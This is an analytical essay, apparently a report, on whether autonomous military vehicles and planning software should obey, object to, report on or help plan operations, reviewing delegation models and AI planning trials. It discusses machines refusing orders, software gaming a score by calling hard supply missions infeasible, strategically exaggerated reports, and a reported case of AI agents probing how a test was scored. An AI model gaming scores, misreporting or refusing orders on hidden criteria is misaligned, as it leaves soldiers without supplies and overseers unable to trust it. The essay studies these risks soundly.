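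But perhaps she wants the enemy to see the vehicle, to draw attention from an attack elsewhere. If being seen is worth 100 minutes to her, the open road's penalty is minus 20 minutes, and the robot's correction leaves her 75 minutes worse off. The software's arithmetic was right, but its model of her aims included only time and risk, not deception. With these numbers, disobedience does more harm than good if more than a quarter of such puzzling orders have a reason the software doesn't represent.

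Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the human might care about. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model had extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still gained value. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. In war, the missing features will often be secrets that headquarters has good reason to keep out of a vehicle the enemy might capture.

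Milli and colleagues also offer a way to detect when the software's model leaves out something the commander cares about. If the model includes only time and risk, no sensible weighting of the two can justify a road that is both slower and more dangerous than another. A commander who gives many such orders probably cares about something else. The researchers had a robot obey its first ten orders while it checked how often its model could account for them. If the model accounted for too few, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

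An army could do this in training by having a vehicle obey every order and log each one its software would have rejected. Many rejections would be a reason to distrust the software before distrusting the officers. Milli and colleagues themselves conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Enemies, false alarms and whole fleets

An enemy who learns what makes a unit refuse can trigger refusals deliberately. If vehicles stop for anything marked with a red cross, a few painted sheets could block a road. Mirsky raises a related danger, that an attacker could use a machine's ability to disobey to bypass its safeguards, and calls for a second layer of protection. But obedient machines can be manipulated too. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that a hostile actor can distract an operator, who then overlooks a drone heading into danger. An enemy with a captured radio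 could also more easily misuse a vehicle that never questions orders. The painted sheets would be less effective if the vehicle sent an officer a picture and asked for instructions instead of refusing outright, because the officer could then order it to continue.

False alarms would be a problem even without an enemy. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of lawful orders. Out of 10,000 orders, it would flag about 10 unlawful ones and 200 lawful ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. That may be acceptable for the sake of stopping crimes if each alarm takes up a minute of an officer's time, but no army would accept it if each one left a platoon without ammunition. This is the best reason to give units a broad power to object and only a very narrow power to refuse. Mirsky also warns that a machine that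 contradicts people's intuition can lose their trust even when it is right.

The objection from divided authority is harder to answer. A vehicle that stays behind can expose the units that rely on it. A lieutenant who refuses an order can do the same, but his refusal doesn't make every other lieutenant refuse at once. Forty vehicles with the same software would all refuse the same order together, whether their reason was good or bad. Testing the software on sample orders before the operation would reveal some of these cases in time for the staff to change the plan or the rule, but it would miss refusals of orders that nobody thought to test.

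Mirsky wants human developers to keep control of the thresholds for a machine's disobedience, within a regulatory framework. In an army, that would let a private company's engineers decide which orders a vehicle questions. Commanders would have reason to insist that the armed forces write the rules for disobedience themselves and that officers can read them.

A machine's objection differs from a developer's limits on use. A unit objects to a particular order, for a reason the commander can examine and answer. A developer sets its limits before anyone gives an order, and no officer in the field can argue with them. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was about such limits, not a machine's objection to an order. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon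 wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The two can overlap, because a company can train its limits into a model, and a vehicle that runs on the model may then refuse an order for reasons its commander has never seen.

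## How much a unit's local knowledge is worth

Most arguments for consulting units, or letting them plan or object, assume they have information headquarters needs. The record of the collapsed wall is one example, but much of what a unit records would not change a plan.

### What a unit may have on record

A robot's computer may hold at least five kinds of information that headquarters lacks. Some of it fits into a short message, but the rest is useful only once somebody works out what it means for a particular route.

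| Kind | What a short message can carry | What matters only as part of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Battery at 64 per cent | Whether that covers a steep route with a full load |
| Faults | One motor overheats | How long a climb the motor can stand |
| Sensor view | Wall across both lanes at 11 p.m. | Which stretches of a route the sensors can't see ahead |
| Terrain | Soft ground by the culvert | How much the load will slow the vehicle there |
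| Link quality | Signal strength on last night's route | Where to stop and ask before contact ends |

The facts in the middle column are a weak reason to give a unit a part in planning, since the staff can use them without the unit's help, as they would a weather report. The right-hand column gives a better reason. Suppose a full battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours, and the steep route takes 8 with healthy motors but 11 with a worn one. A staff that hears only "battery full, one motor worn" may send the vehicle up a route it can't finish. The vehicle's software can calculate that the route would take 11, but so can a copy at headquarters if it has the same facts.

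Headquarters has more trouble with information that is too bulky to send or goes out of date on the way. Sensor and terrain data can be both. Link quality is also hard to report, because a vehicle in a dead zone can't send a message from there. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, point out that planning a small robot's movement and planning its communications depend on each other, since the robot can improve its chance of communicating by moving to a suitable place. The survey mostly covers work from before 2010, but hills still block radio signals.

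### Hayek's man on the spot

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy. He thought the answer depended on whether it was easier to give a central authority all the relevant knowledge or to give individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together.

Hayek favoured the individuals, because so much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics leave out such knowledge, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Similarly, a map that classes a road as "paved, two lanes" leaves out the collapsed wall.

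Hayek wrote that a person's local knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it "are left to him or are made with his active coöperation". Consulting a unit before the plan is fixed could count as active cooperation. His argument is therefore a reason to involve the unit in planning, but it doesn't settle whether to consult the unit or let it plan for itself.

Hayek also thought that the "man on the spot" couldn't decide what to do from local facts alone. In a market, prices supply much of the other information he needs. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why the price rose.

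A military unit has no such price to go by. When engineers decide to blow up a bridge, a supply robot can't learn from a rising price that it should avoid the bridge. The bids in a task auction come closest, but they include only the vehicles' own costs, unless someone adds a charge for getting in an ambulance's way. Young and Kott also warn that commanders find market-like behaviour harder to understand and control.

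Traders and robots also differ in who suffers from a mistake. A trader who misjudges the demand for tin loses money and has a reason to be more careful. When a robot misjudges a road, the platoon goes without ammunition, and the robot drives out the next night with the same software unless an engineer changes it.

The last difference favours headquarters. Hayek had in mind knowledge that people could hardly write down, whereas a lidar record is already a file. The staff must still find the relevant part and receive it in time, but better software and radios can help with both.

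### When to ask and when to delegate

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) uses a simple economic model to show that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large compared with the superior's uncertainty. Advice is less useful because the subordinate shades it to get the decision they prefer.

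Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the model in 1982. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses its standard version, which is easy to apply to the supply robot. Suppose the staff must decide how far from a shelled road the robot should travel, on a scale from 0 (on the road) to 1 (as far away as the map allows). The best distance, θ, depends on damage that only the robot has recorded. To the staff, every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The loss is the square of the difference between the chosen distance and θ.

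The robot's makers have set its software to protect the vehicle, so it would always choose θ + b, which is farther from the road than the commander wants by a small amount, b.

If the commander delegates the choice to the robot, the loss is always b². If the staff decides without the robot, its best choice is the middle of the scale, 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the robot sends a truthful and complete report, the staff picks θ and the loss is zero.

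The result is less obvious when the software chooses its report to get the distance it scores highest. The staff expects exaggeration and discounts the report, so the software exaggerates more, until precise numbers carry no information. With b = 0.1, a single report can credibly convey at most whether θ is below or above 0.3. The staff then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If θ is exactly 0.3, the software scores 0.4 highest, which is equally far from both. It does better with the low report when θ is below 0.3 and with the high one when θ is above 0.3, so it has no reason to misreport.

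A range of length L leaves an average squared error of L²/12, and θ falls within the range with probability L. With ranges of length 0.3 and 0.7, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Once b reaches 0.25, even this two-way report conveys no information, and the staff would do just as well deciding alone.

| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, complete report | 0 | 0 |
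| Delegation with a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Strategic report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Deciding without the unit | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the gap is small, delegation loses about a third as much as strategic reporting. Delegating to the robot and ignoring it are equally good at a gap of about 0.29, and at 0.3 delegation is slightly worse.

This model has a close counterpart to the delegation limits that armies would set for a unit. Goltsman and colleagues prove that when the subordinate is strategic and the gap b is below one half, the best binding rule lets the subordinate choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. With b = 0.3, the robot could choose any distance up to 0.7. The rule sets no minimum because the software always errs towards too much distance. At a gap of one half or more, the best rule fixes the distance at 0.5.

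A truthful report beats every form of delegation, however large the gap in priorities, because the staff applies its own priorities to the robot's facts. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates Crawford and Sobel's finding that a strategic sender reveals everything it knows in a single exchange only if the gap b is zero. But a robot needn't be strategic, because its makers can have it send the lidar record regardless of what the staff will do with it. A company can't do that with a division manager. If the makers train the software on rewards that depend on the staff's reaction, however, it might learn to exaggerate damage to get a safer route. Keeping the reporting software separate from the software that scores routes would reduce that risk.

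### Reports that don't arrive

Jamming may stop a truthful report from reaching the staff. Suppose the report gets through with probability p, and the staff picks 0.5 when it doesn't. Asking then loses (1 − p)/12 on average, so delegation is better whenever p is below 1 − 12b². With b = 0.1, asking is better only if more than 88 per cent of reports get through. With b = 0.2, the threshold falls to 52 per cent. With b = 0.3, asking is better even if no reports get through, because 0.5 is a better choice on average than the robot's.

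A commander can also combine the two by having the robot ask first and choose for itself only if it gets no answer. If half the reports get through and b is 0.1, asking alone loses 0.042, delegation loses 0.01 and the combination loses 0.005. This assumes that the robot's software can tell when a message has failed and that waiting for an answer does little harm. The cap should also stay in force during jamming, unlike the detour limit in the evacuation story, which jamming lifted.

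Changes to the model can weaken the advantage of delegation over strategic reports. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) cites work in which asking a subordinate for a report can be better than delegating if the subordinate is imperfectly informed, as a robot with a narrow field of view is. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that reports can also be better than delegation when they pass through an intermediary with the opposite bias. An overcautious robot's reports might therefore be more useful if they were first filtered by a logistics officer who cares mostly about speed.

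For some yes-or-no decisions, it makes no difference who decides. In the model in *Accept or Reject*, an uninformed superior who follows a biased subordinate's recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates the decision. Deciding whether a road is open is closer to that case than deciding how far from the road a robot should travel.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A veto distorts a plan only if the subordinate shapes its proposal to get past it, so the finding seems to count against having a commander approve a unit's plan only when the unit would do this. If the software would propose the same route with or without a veto, the commander loses only the time spent reviewing it.

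Operations with several units also require coordination. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a company whose division managers each have private information and their own interests. A greater need to coordinate makes the managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters, so decentralisation can work better than centralisation even when coordination is extremely important. Vehicles that report truthfully wouldn't communicate worse with headquarters for this reason. In the earlier example with two vehicles, headquarters needed only one truthful report to find the faster plan.

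The case for delegation therefore depends largely on whether a unit's reports are truthful and can get through. Armies can test both before a battle by comparing a vehicle's reports with its raw records and by jamming its radio.

### A search with a robot that plans

*Plan or not* (2014) tested whether a human-robot team does better when the robot can plan. Nineteen students each worked with a simulated humanoid robot in an office building after a disaster. They had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many of the building's 16 rooms as possible. The students saw the building only through the robot's camera and also had to solve visual puzzles, which stood in for a rescue team's other work.

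Both versions of the robot listed the actions possible at each moment. The planning version also highlighted the next step in its own plan and took it if the student didn't respond within ten seconds. The other version waited for the student to choose. One minute into the task, the students received a list of doors that might be blocked. The robot didn't have this list and could discover a blocked door only by pushing it.

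Teams with the planning robot reported more rooms than teams with the robot that couldn't plan. The planning robot also took less of the students' attention, so the researchers estimated that one person could handle 2.30 planning robots, compared with 1.66 of the other kind. The planning robot working alone did at least as well as the teams whose robot couldn't plan, even though it had no list of blocked doors. Students with the planning robot increasingly let it work on its own, but stepped in more often as time ran out.

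Yet they didn't rate their mental workload any lower than the other students did. The researchers suggest that people relied on themselves at first because they didn't yet trust the robot. The researchers had also expected students to be less aware of what the robot was doing when it did the planning, but they found no significant drop. This is weak evidence that awareness held up, because the reported p-value is 0.67 but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.08, and with only 19 people there could still have been a real loss.

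The experiment suggests that a robot with a plan can save a busy person's attention, but it provides little evidence about the value of a unit's local knowledge, because the human had the information about the doors. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of initiative. One robot moved on after ten seconds while the other stood still, so some of the extra rooms may have come from less waiting.

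In the later experiment with 27 people, the robot did have the newer map, but the participants didn't have to use its information to make their own plan, as a military staff would have to.

### What the sensors miss or get wrong

A staff can misunderstand a correct report because robots and people describe the same place differently. Young and Kott give the example of a soldier who tells a robot to watch "a shed in the back". The robot's map may show the shed only as a box of certain dimensions, or may not yet cover the back of the building. Likewise, a robot's report of an "obstacle, 1.4 metres high, both lanes" could refer to a collapsed wall, a parked trailer or a barricade with people behind it, each of which calls for a different plan.

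Young and Kott expect robots to perceive some things much better than people and others much worse, and they expect commanders to find this hard to get used to. Staff who trust a robot's distance estimates because they have always been right might also trust its judgement of whether a building is empty.

The enemy can also deceive the sensors. A painted screen, for instance, can look like a wall to a camera. False satellite navigation signals are harder to notice, because the unit's record can be accurate but assigned to the wrong street. Young and Kott warn that an intelligent enemy could easily fool the simple acoustic sensors that troops leave behind to watch a building. Those sensors are not robots, but Young and Kott also criticize most research on robot patrols for ignoring an enemy who watches the patrols and adapts.

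A little deception can make a report much less valuable. Suppose one road in five is blocked, and a robot's software recognises 95 per cent of blocked roads but also reports 5 per cent of open ones as blocked. About 83 per cent of the roads it reports as blocked will be blocked. If the enemy then makes one open road in four look blocked, that figure falls to about 45 per cent. A second vehicle with the same sensors wouldn't help much, because the same disguise would probably fool it too. A drone overhead might see that the road is open.

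Jamming is therefore a reason to let the unit plan for itself, but deception is a reason to have it report to the staff, who can compare its record with other sources. A unit that plans alone may choose its route as if the false wall were real. An army that expects both jamming and deception might let a vehicle avoid a suspicious road on its own authority but require a second source before closing the road to everyone else.

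Even a unit with perfect sensors covers only part of the field. Young and Kott describe one way to cover more of it, merging maps from several robots, and note that this is hard when the robots' positions are uncertain. If two robots record the same wall at locations 30 metres apart, the merged map may show two walls and no way between them.

### A trial of consultation

To measure what consultation is worth, an army could reverse the experiment with the blocked doors and give the new information to the robots. Staffs would plan supply runs over ground that had changed since their maps were made, and the vehicles would have recorded some of the changes the night before. Each mission would use one of four arrangements, chosen at random:

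- Headquarters plans from its own maps and hears nothing from the vehicles.
- Headquarters also receives each vehicle's status and the obstacles on record, but no proposals.
- Headquarters receives the same facts together with proposed routes, and can question them before it fixes the plan.
- Each vehicle plans its own route within delegation limits.

The most useful test would compare how well staffs plan with only the facts their vehicles report and with the vehicles' proposals as well. If staffs did equally well with both, the army would need better reporting from its vehicles and could leave the planning to people. Some test missions should include jamming, and some should include false obstacles. In others, the vehicles should have nothing new to report, because consultation takes time even when it doesn't change the plan.

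The vehicles would then have to drive the routes, because a plan that looks good on a map may fail at the culvert. The researchers would record late deliveries, lost vehicles and the hours staff spent planning. They could also work out the best plan for each mission using all the facts, and calculate what share of the possible improvement consultation achieved. In the model with b = 0.1, a truthful report achieves all of that improvement, full delegation 88 per cent and a strategic report 63 per cent.

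Such a trial would have to be much larger than one with 19 students. If consultation raised on-time deliveries from 60 to 75 per cent, researchers would need about 150 missions under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few armies would drive 600 supply runs for an experiment, so most missions would have to be simulated. Real vehicles could then repeat a random sample of them to check whether the simulator had left out real conditions, such as mud.

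## How good machine-made plans are

Any trial of consulting autonomous units on plans needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones, and armies have no agreed measure. Researchers have counted plans that seemed workable, compared plans drafted by software with students' work, and awarded points in a computer game. Almost all tested planning software or simulated agents rather than autonomous units.

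### The Nellis sprint

The best-known result comes from an experiment that the US Air Force's Shadow Operations Center-Nellis hosted in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied planning software. The software and a group of American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting ship.

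Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. With the best tool, 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the 97 per cent figure had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written material into a form its software could use. The human planners got the same briefing of about 20 pages, but often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and given them work outside their normal training.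 One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The weapons data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures the participants normally used.

The comparison is also between the best software and typical people. Suppose each of seven tools wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being valid. Luck alone would then raise the best tool's score to about 91 per cent on average. Henley does not report the other tools' scores or the number of plans.

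A commander also needs only one good plan. If a staff prepares three, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid, at least one will be valid 86 per cent of the time. The staff still has to recognise a valid plan, but its disadvantage is smaller than the two percentages suggest.

Software had done less well in an earlier sprint, in July, where the task was to match weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), it wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people wrote three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked, and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

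The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people in July. It also says that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Because one adjustment could change the score so much, the score is weak evidence of how well machines plan in general.

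Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to read all 300.

Ohlund said none of the tools in the September sprint was ready for operational use. In his team's scheme, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The sprint is good evidence that software can quickly turn well-prepared data into options worth reading, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff working in its own field.

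### What "viable" leaves out

War on the Rocks explains that "viable" essentially meant workable within constraints such as fuel and the composition of the force. Ohlund similarly says the software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A plan can satisfy all of these and still be much worse than another viable plan.

It can also fail because the enemy adapts. Suppose the supply robot has three viable routes, and its software always picks the fastest. The software would get a perfect score in a test without an enemy. But an enemy with a single ambush party could watch a few runs, wait on the fastest road and catch the robot every night. If the software picked a route at random each night, the party would catch the robot one night in three on average.

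A check will not catch mistakes caused by false data if the checker uses the same data as the planner. Suppose a plan works only if three separate facts are true, and the enemy has falsified one fact in ten. All three facts would be true for about 73 per cent of plans, and about 71 per cent of plans with a 97 per cent viability score would work. War on the Rocks warns that an adversary could exploit planning software in this way, using decoy formations and false signals.

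The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund's list doesn't include legality. A plan could have enough fuel and the right aircraft but an unlawful target.

### Tests of mission analysis

Two staff colleges have tried language models in realistic planning exercises. At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way. Two others did the same work with AI agents that they had built on a platform from the software company Palantir. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) gives the results:

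| | 14 students | Two students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 5 hours | 2 hours, including one to set up the agents |
| Total working time | About 70 hours | 4 hours |
| Match with the 14 students' briefing | Used as the standard | 60% |
| Match without slides that relied on visuals | Used as the standard | 90% |

The agents could describe maps but not draw them, which explains most of the missing 40 per cent. In the intelligence section, which needs many maps, the match was only 30 per cent. The briefing also lacked elements such as risk assessments, because nobody had included them in the agents' instructions. The problem and mission statements, however, were clearer and more concise than the students'.

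The saving in labour is impressive, but the scoring makes the quality hard to judge. A perfect score meant an exact match with the students' work, so the software would have scored higher by repeating their mistakes than by correcting them. The result also comes from a single comparison, written up by an instructor and a student at the college. Neither team went on to fight the battle, so nobody knows which analysis would have led to a better plan.

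The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave some of its students a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025) studied the results in *Human-Machine Planning*, using surveys and the vendor's usage figures. Students used the model mostly in the early steps, particularly mission analysis. Fewer students used it in later steps, but they rated its answers more highly, perhaps because only the most skilled or enthusiastic users were left.

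Students were also keener to use the model outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, used it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialities, and they often found the output redundant. The college didn't score the plans, so the exercises can't show whether the model improved them. They do suggest that officers use such tools most in unfamiliar fields, where they are least able to spot errors.

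A larger test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), had 20 current language models write mission analyses for ten invented crises. Each model received ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the results against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that experts had written. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which makes the Donovan system that the Army War College used.

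In the weighted score, a critical requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2. A wrong move loses 5 or 9 points. For example, an analysis of the supply run might have two critical requirements and one important one, for a total of 23 points. If it meets one critical requirement and the important one, but loses 5 points for treating old photographs as current, it scores (9 + 5 − 5) / 23, or 0.39.

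The best model scored 0.574 and got 62 per cent of all items right, which includes wrong moves that it avoided. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate depended heavily on how much inference a requirement needed:

- Models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document answered outright.
- They met 49 per cent of those that meant combining several documents.
- They met 33 per cent of those that appeared in no document and called for a planner's judgement.

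One crisis combined a no-fly zone to protect civilians in Cuba with an instruction to prepare plans for regime change in case the president ordered it. A good analysis had to point out the tension between the two and keep them separate. Models were generally better at carrying forward stated limits than at predicting which decisions the commander would face. At least six in ten of their failures were omissions, which are hard to spot in a fluent document. Each analysis also contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list.

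There was no human-written analysis for comparison, so the 62 per cent score doesn't show that the models did worse than a staff would have. The expert planners also had limited agreement on the grading. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of planners averaged 0.43, and the grading model's agreement with the majority of planners was 0.54. Still, the results are a reason to have people do their own mission analysis and use the software's version as a second opinion.

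### A plan played out in a game

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested COA-GPT, the Army's experimental planning system, by having its plans carried out in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that replaced the usual units with tanks, infantry and aircraft. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

COA-GPT ran on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 Vision, language models from 2023. It gave each unit one command at the start, and the unit followed it until the battle ended. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across a bridge. For each version of the system, Goecks and Waytowich ran five plans ten times each.

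Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. But the feedback contained many tactical ideas, including sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, using only the scout at one bridge, and splitting most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. The comparison was therefore partly between two people's tactics.

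The expert could also change commands throughout the battle, which probably helps explain why the expert lost fewer units. Goecks and Waytowich think COA-GPT may have lost more units because it gave only a single command, at the start. Autonomous units that could adjust their own part of the plan might avoid some of those losses, but the experiment didn't test that.

The simulated enemy was much easier to fight than a real one, because it defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich call this simplistic and want future simulations to include enemy commanders with intentions and strategies.

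The Army Research Laboratory published its account of the 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin before the exercise ended. The account describes a goal of cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds, and further research planned on how such software changes a staff's job, but it gives no results on how good the plans were. The brigade at Fort Polk, which kept software out of course-of-action development, offers no comparison either.

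### Civilian targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what language models choose when some available targets are unlawful. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each country chose from 30 actions, half of which were strikes. The targets included five civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use sites, such as power stations and railway stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

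The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and to aim only at the latter. A strike on the hospital therefore counted as crossing a red line. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, depending on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
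|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

The choice of model therefore also affected the level of legal risk, although only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear. The models' choices also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated a death toll for each civilian or dual-use target, based on past attacks. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

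If every country took three actions in every turn, a simulation contained 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 picked civilian targets in about 1.4 per cent of them. At this rate, a staff that received 100 proposals an hour would see, on average, more than one proposed strike on civilian targets every hour.

Drinkall presents the study as an illustration of the risk, not a forecast. About half of the actions the models could choose were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the models are now dated. They also played governments, not military planners. No people played the same simulation, so it can't show whether officers would have done better. One small hint that they might have comes from the Army War College exercise on a Chinese cyber-attack, where Wilcox and Metcalf report that the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation.

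### From headquarters to a vehicle

All these systems could use a large computer, either directly or over a good connection. A vehicle whose communications are jammed has only its own processor and battery. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 16 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, a common precision. Engineers can shrink it to 4 gigabytes by storing each parameter in 4 bits, but this makes the numbers less exact.

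*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how limited hardware and missing information affect the military decisions of nine models, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Small models designed for portable hardware broke the law of war in nearly 70 per cent of the situations where a legal limit applied. The scenarios deliberately included legal dilemmas, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary missions. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers compressed models to 4 bits or removed part of the information. Making models write out their reasoning reduced violations, but doing this on a vehicle would take extra time and power.

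These are good reasons not to let a small model on a vehicle propose a whole operation. That model would also have much less information than the models in MA-Bench, which were given every document and still missed most of the unstated judgements.

However, the supply robot doesn't need a language model to plan its own route. Ordinary search software on a modest computer can find the quickest path using a map of roads and travel times. Wilcox and Metcalf report that language models in War College experiments were unreliable at calculation and spatial reasoning, both of which route planning requires. Planning software's results may therefore overstate how well a unit could design an operation and understate how well it could plan a route.

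### Plans written to satisfy a score

Search software finds the plan that scores best, but the score may leave out part of what the commander wants. In the COA-GPT experiment, a unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed gained 10 points and lost 10, for a net score of zero. If it destroyed one enemy unit first, the net was 10 points. The published scoring also gave no points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission. COA-GPT's instructions described the mission but not the scoring, so its losses aren't evidence that it sacrificed units to raise its score. The older systems that learned through thousands of battles did train on rewards like these.

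A unit with a part in planning has more ways to satisfy a score than one that only drives. Suppose an army rates its supply robots by the share of accepted missions that arrive on time. Of ten requests, seven are easy, with a 95 per cent chance of success, and three are hard, with a 50 per cent chance:

- If the robots accept all ten, they make about 8.2 deliveries on time, for a score of 82 per cent.
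- If their software calls the hard ones infeasible, they make about 6.7 on time, for a score of 95 per cent.

The score goes up while fewer platoons get ammunition, and those that go without are probably the ones under fire. A robot that couldn't turn down missions couldn't raise its score this way. The army could fix the score by counting all ten requests, but the software might then exploit another flaw in the scoring, such as counting a load as delivered when it reaches the platoon's old position.

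Even careful researchers can design a flawed scoring method. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that scores tracked length much more closely without their 3,000-word limit. Training a model on scores without the limit would probably have taught it to write longer analyses, whether or not they were better.

Real systems also give cause for this worry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A route planner that only searches a map can't do anything like that. The risk grows when developers give a unit's software a broad goal, let it choose its methods and train it on a score.

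People also write plans to satisfy a measure, as American units did when they inflated body counts in Vietnam. Staff can guard against this in software by rehearsing situations in which the score conflicts with the commander's purpose. For instance, they can rehearse a case in which the platoon has moved and see whether the software sends ammunition to the new position or to the one that earns points.

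### A test against a live opponent

The consultation trial would be a better test of whether units should help plan if it included a live opponent. The same staffs and vehicles would face that opponent in some missions that the vehicles help plan and in others that they only carry out. The army itself would prepare the data, so that no company could tidy the data to suit its own software.

The opponents should be soldiers who are free to watch the roads, jam radios, build false walls and change their methods. They shouldn't know which arrangement they face. Each group would play several missions in a row against the same arrangement, because a predictable planner may do well at first and badly once the enemy has learnt its patterns.

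Judges who don't know how a plan was made would record whether it achieved the commander's purpose, for example whether the platoon had ammunition when it attacked. Military lawyers would review the plans for legality.

A test that repeats missions against the same opponents needs more missions, because the results aren't independent. If each group plays ten missions and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the army needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many, so the 150 missions per arrangement in the consultation trial would become 285. People would have to play the enemy even in simulated missions. If the vehicles' advantage disappeared after the first few missions in each series, the army would know that the opponents had learnt to predict them, and could then test whether less predictable routes restored the advantage.

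## Whether commanders heed sound objections and reject unsound ones

A unit that can detect flaws in plans is useful only if its commander changes the flawed plans and leaves the others alone. Suppose the supply robot reports a wall across the road. If the wall is there and the commander sends the robot down the road anyway, the ammunition doesn't arrive. If the lidar has registered smoke as a wall and the commander sends the robot another way, the ammunition arrives late for no reason.

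Automation bias makes people yield to a machine's unsound objections, and algorithm aversion makes them ignore its sound ones. But an unbiased commander can also make either mistake, because nobody can tell in advance which objections are sound, and even the best rule for dealing with them will sometimes give the wrong answer.

### When heeding an objection pays

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed, and a unit objects to 80 per cent of flawed plans and 20 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it objects to 80 flawed ones and 180 sound ones, so the commander will find 180 of its 260 objections wrong, or about 69 per cent.

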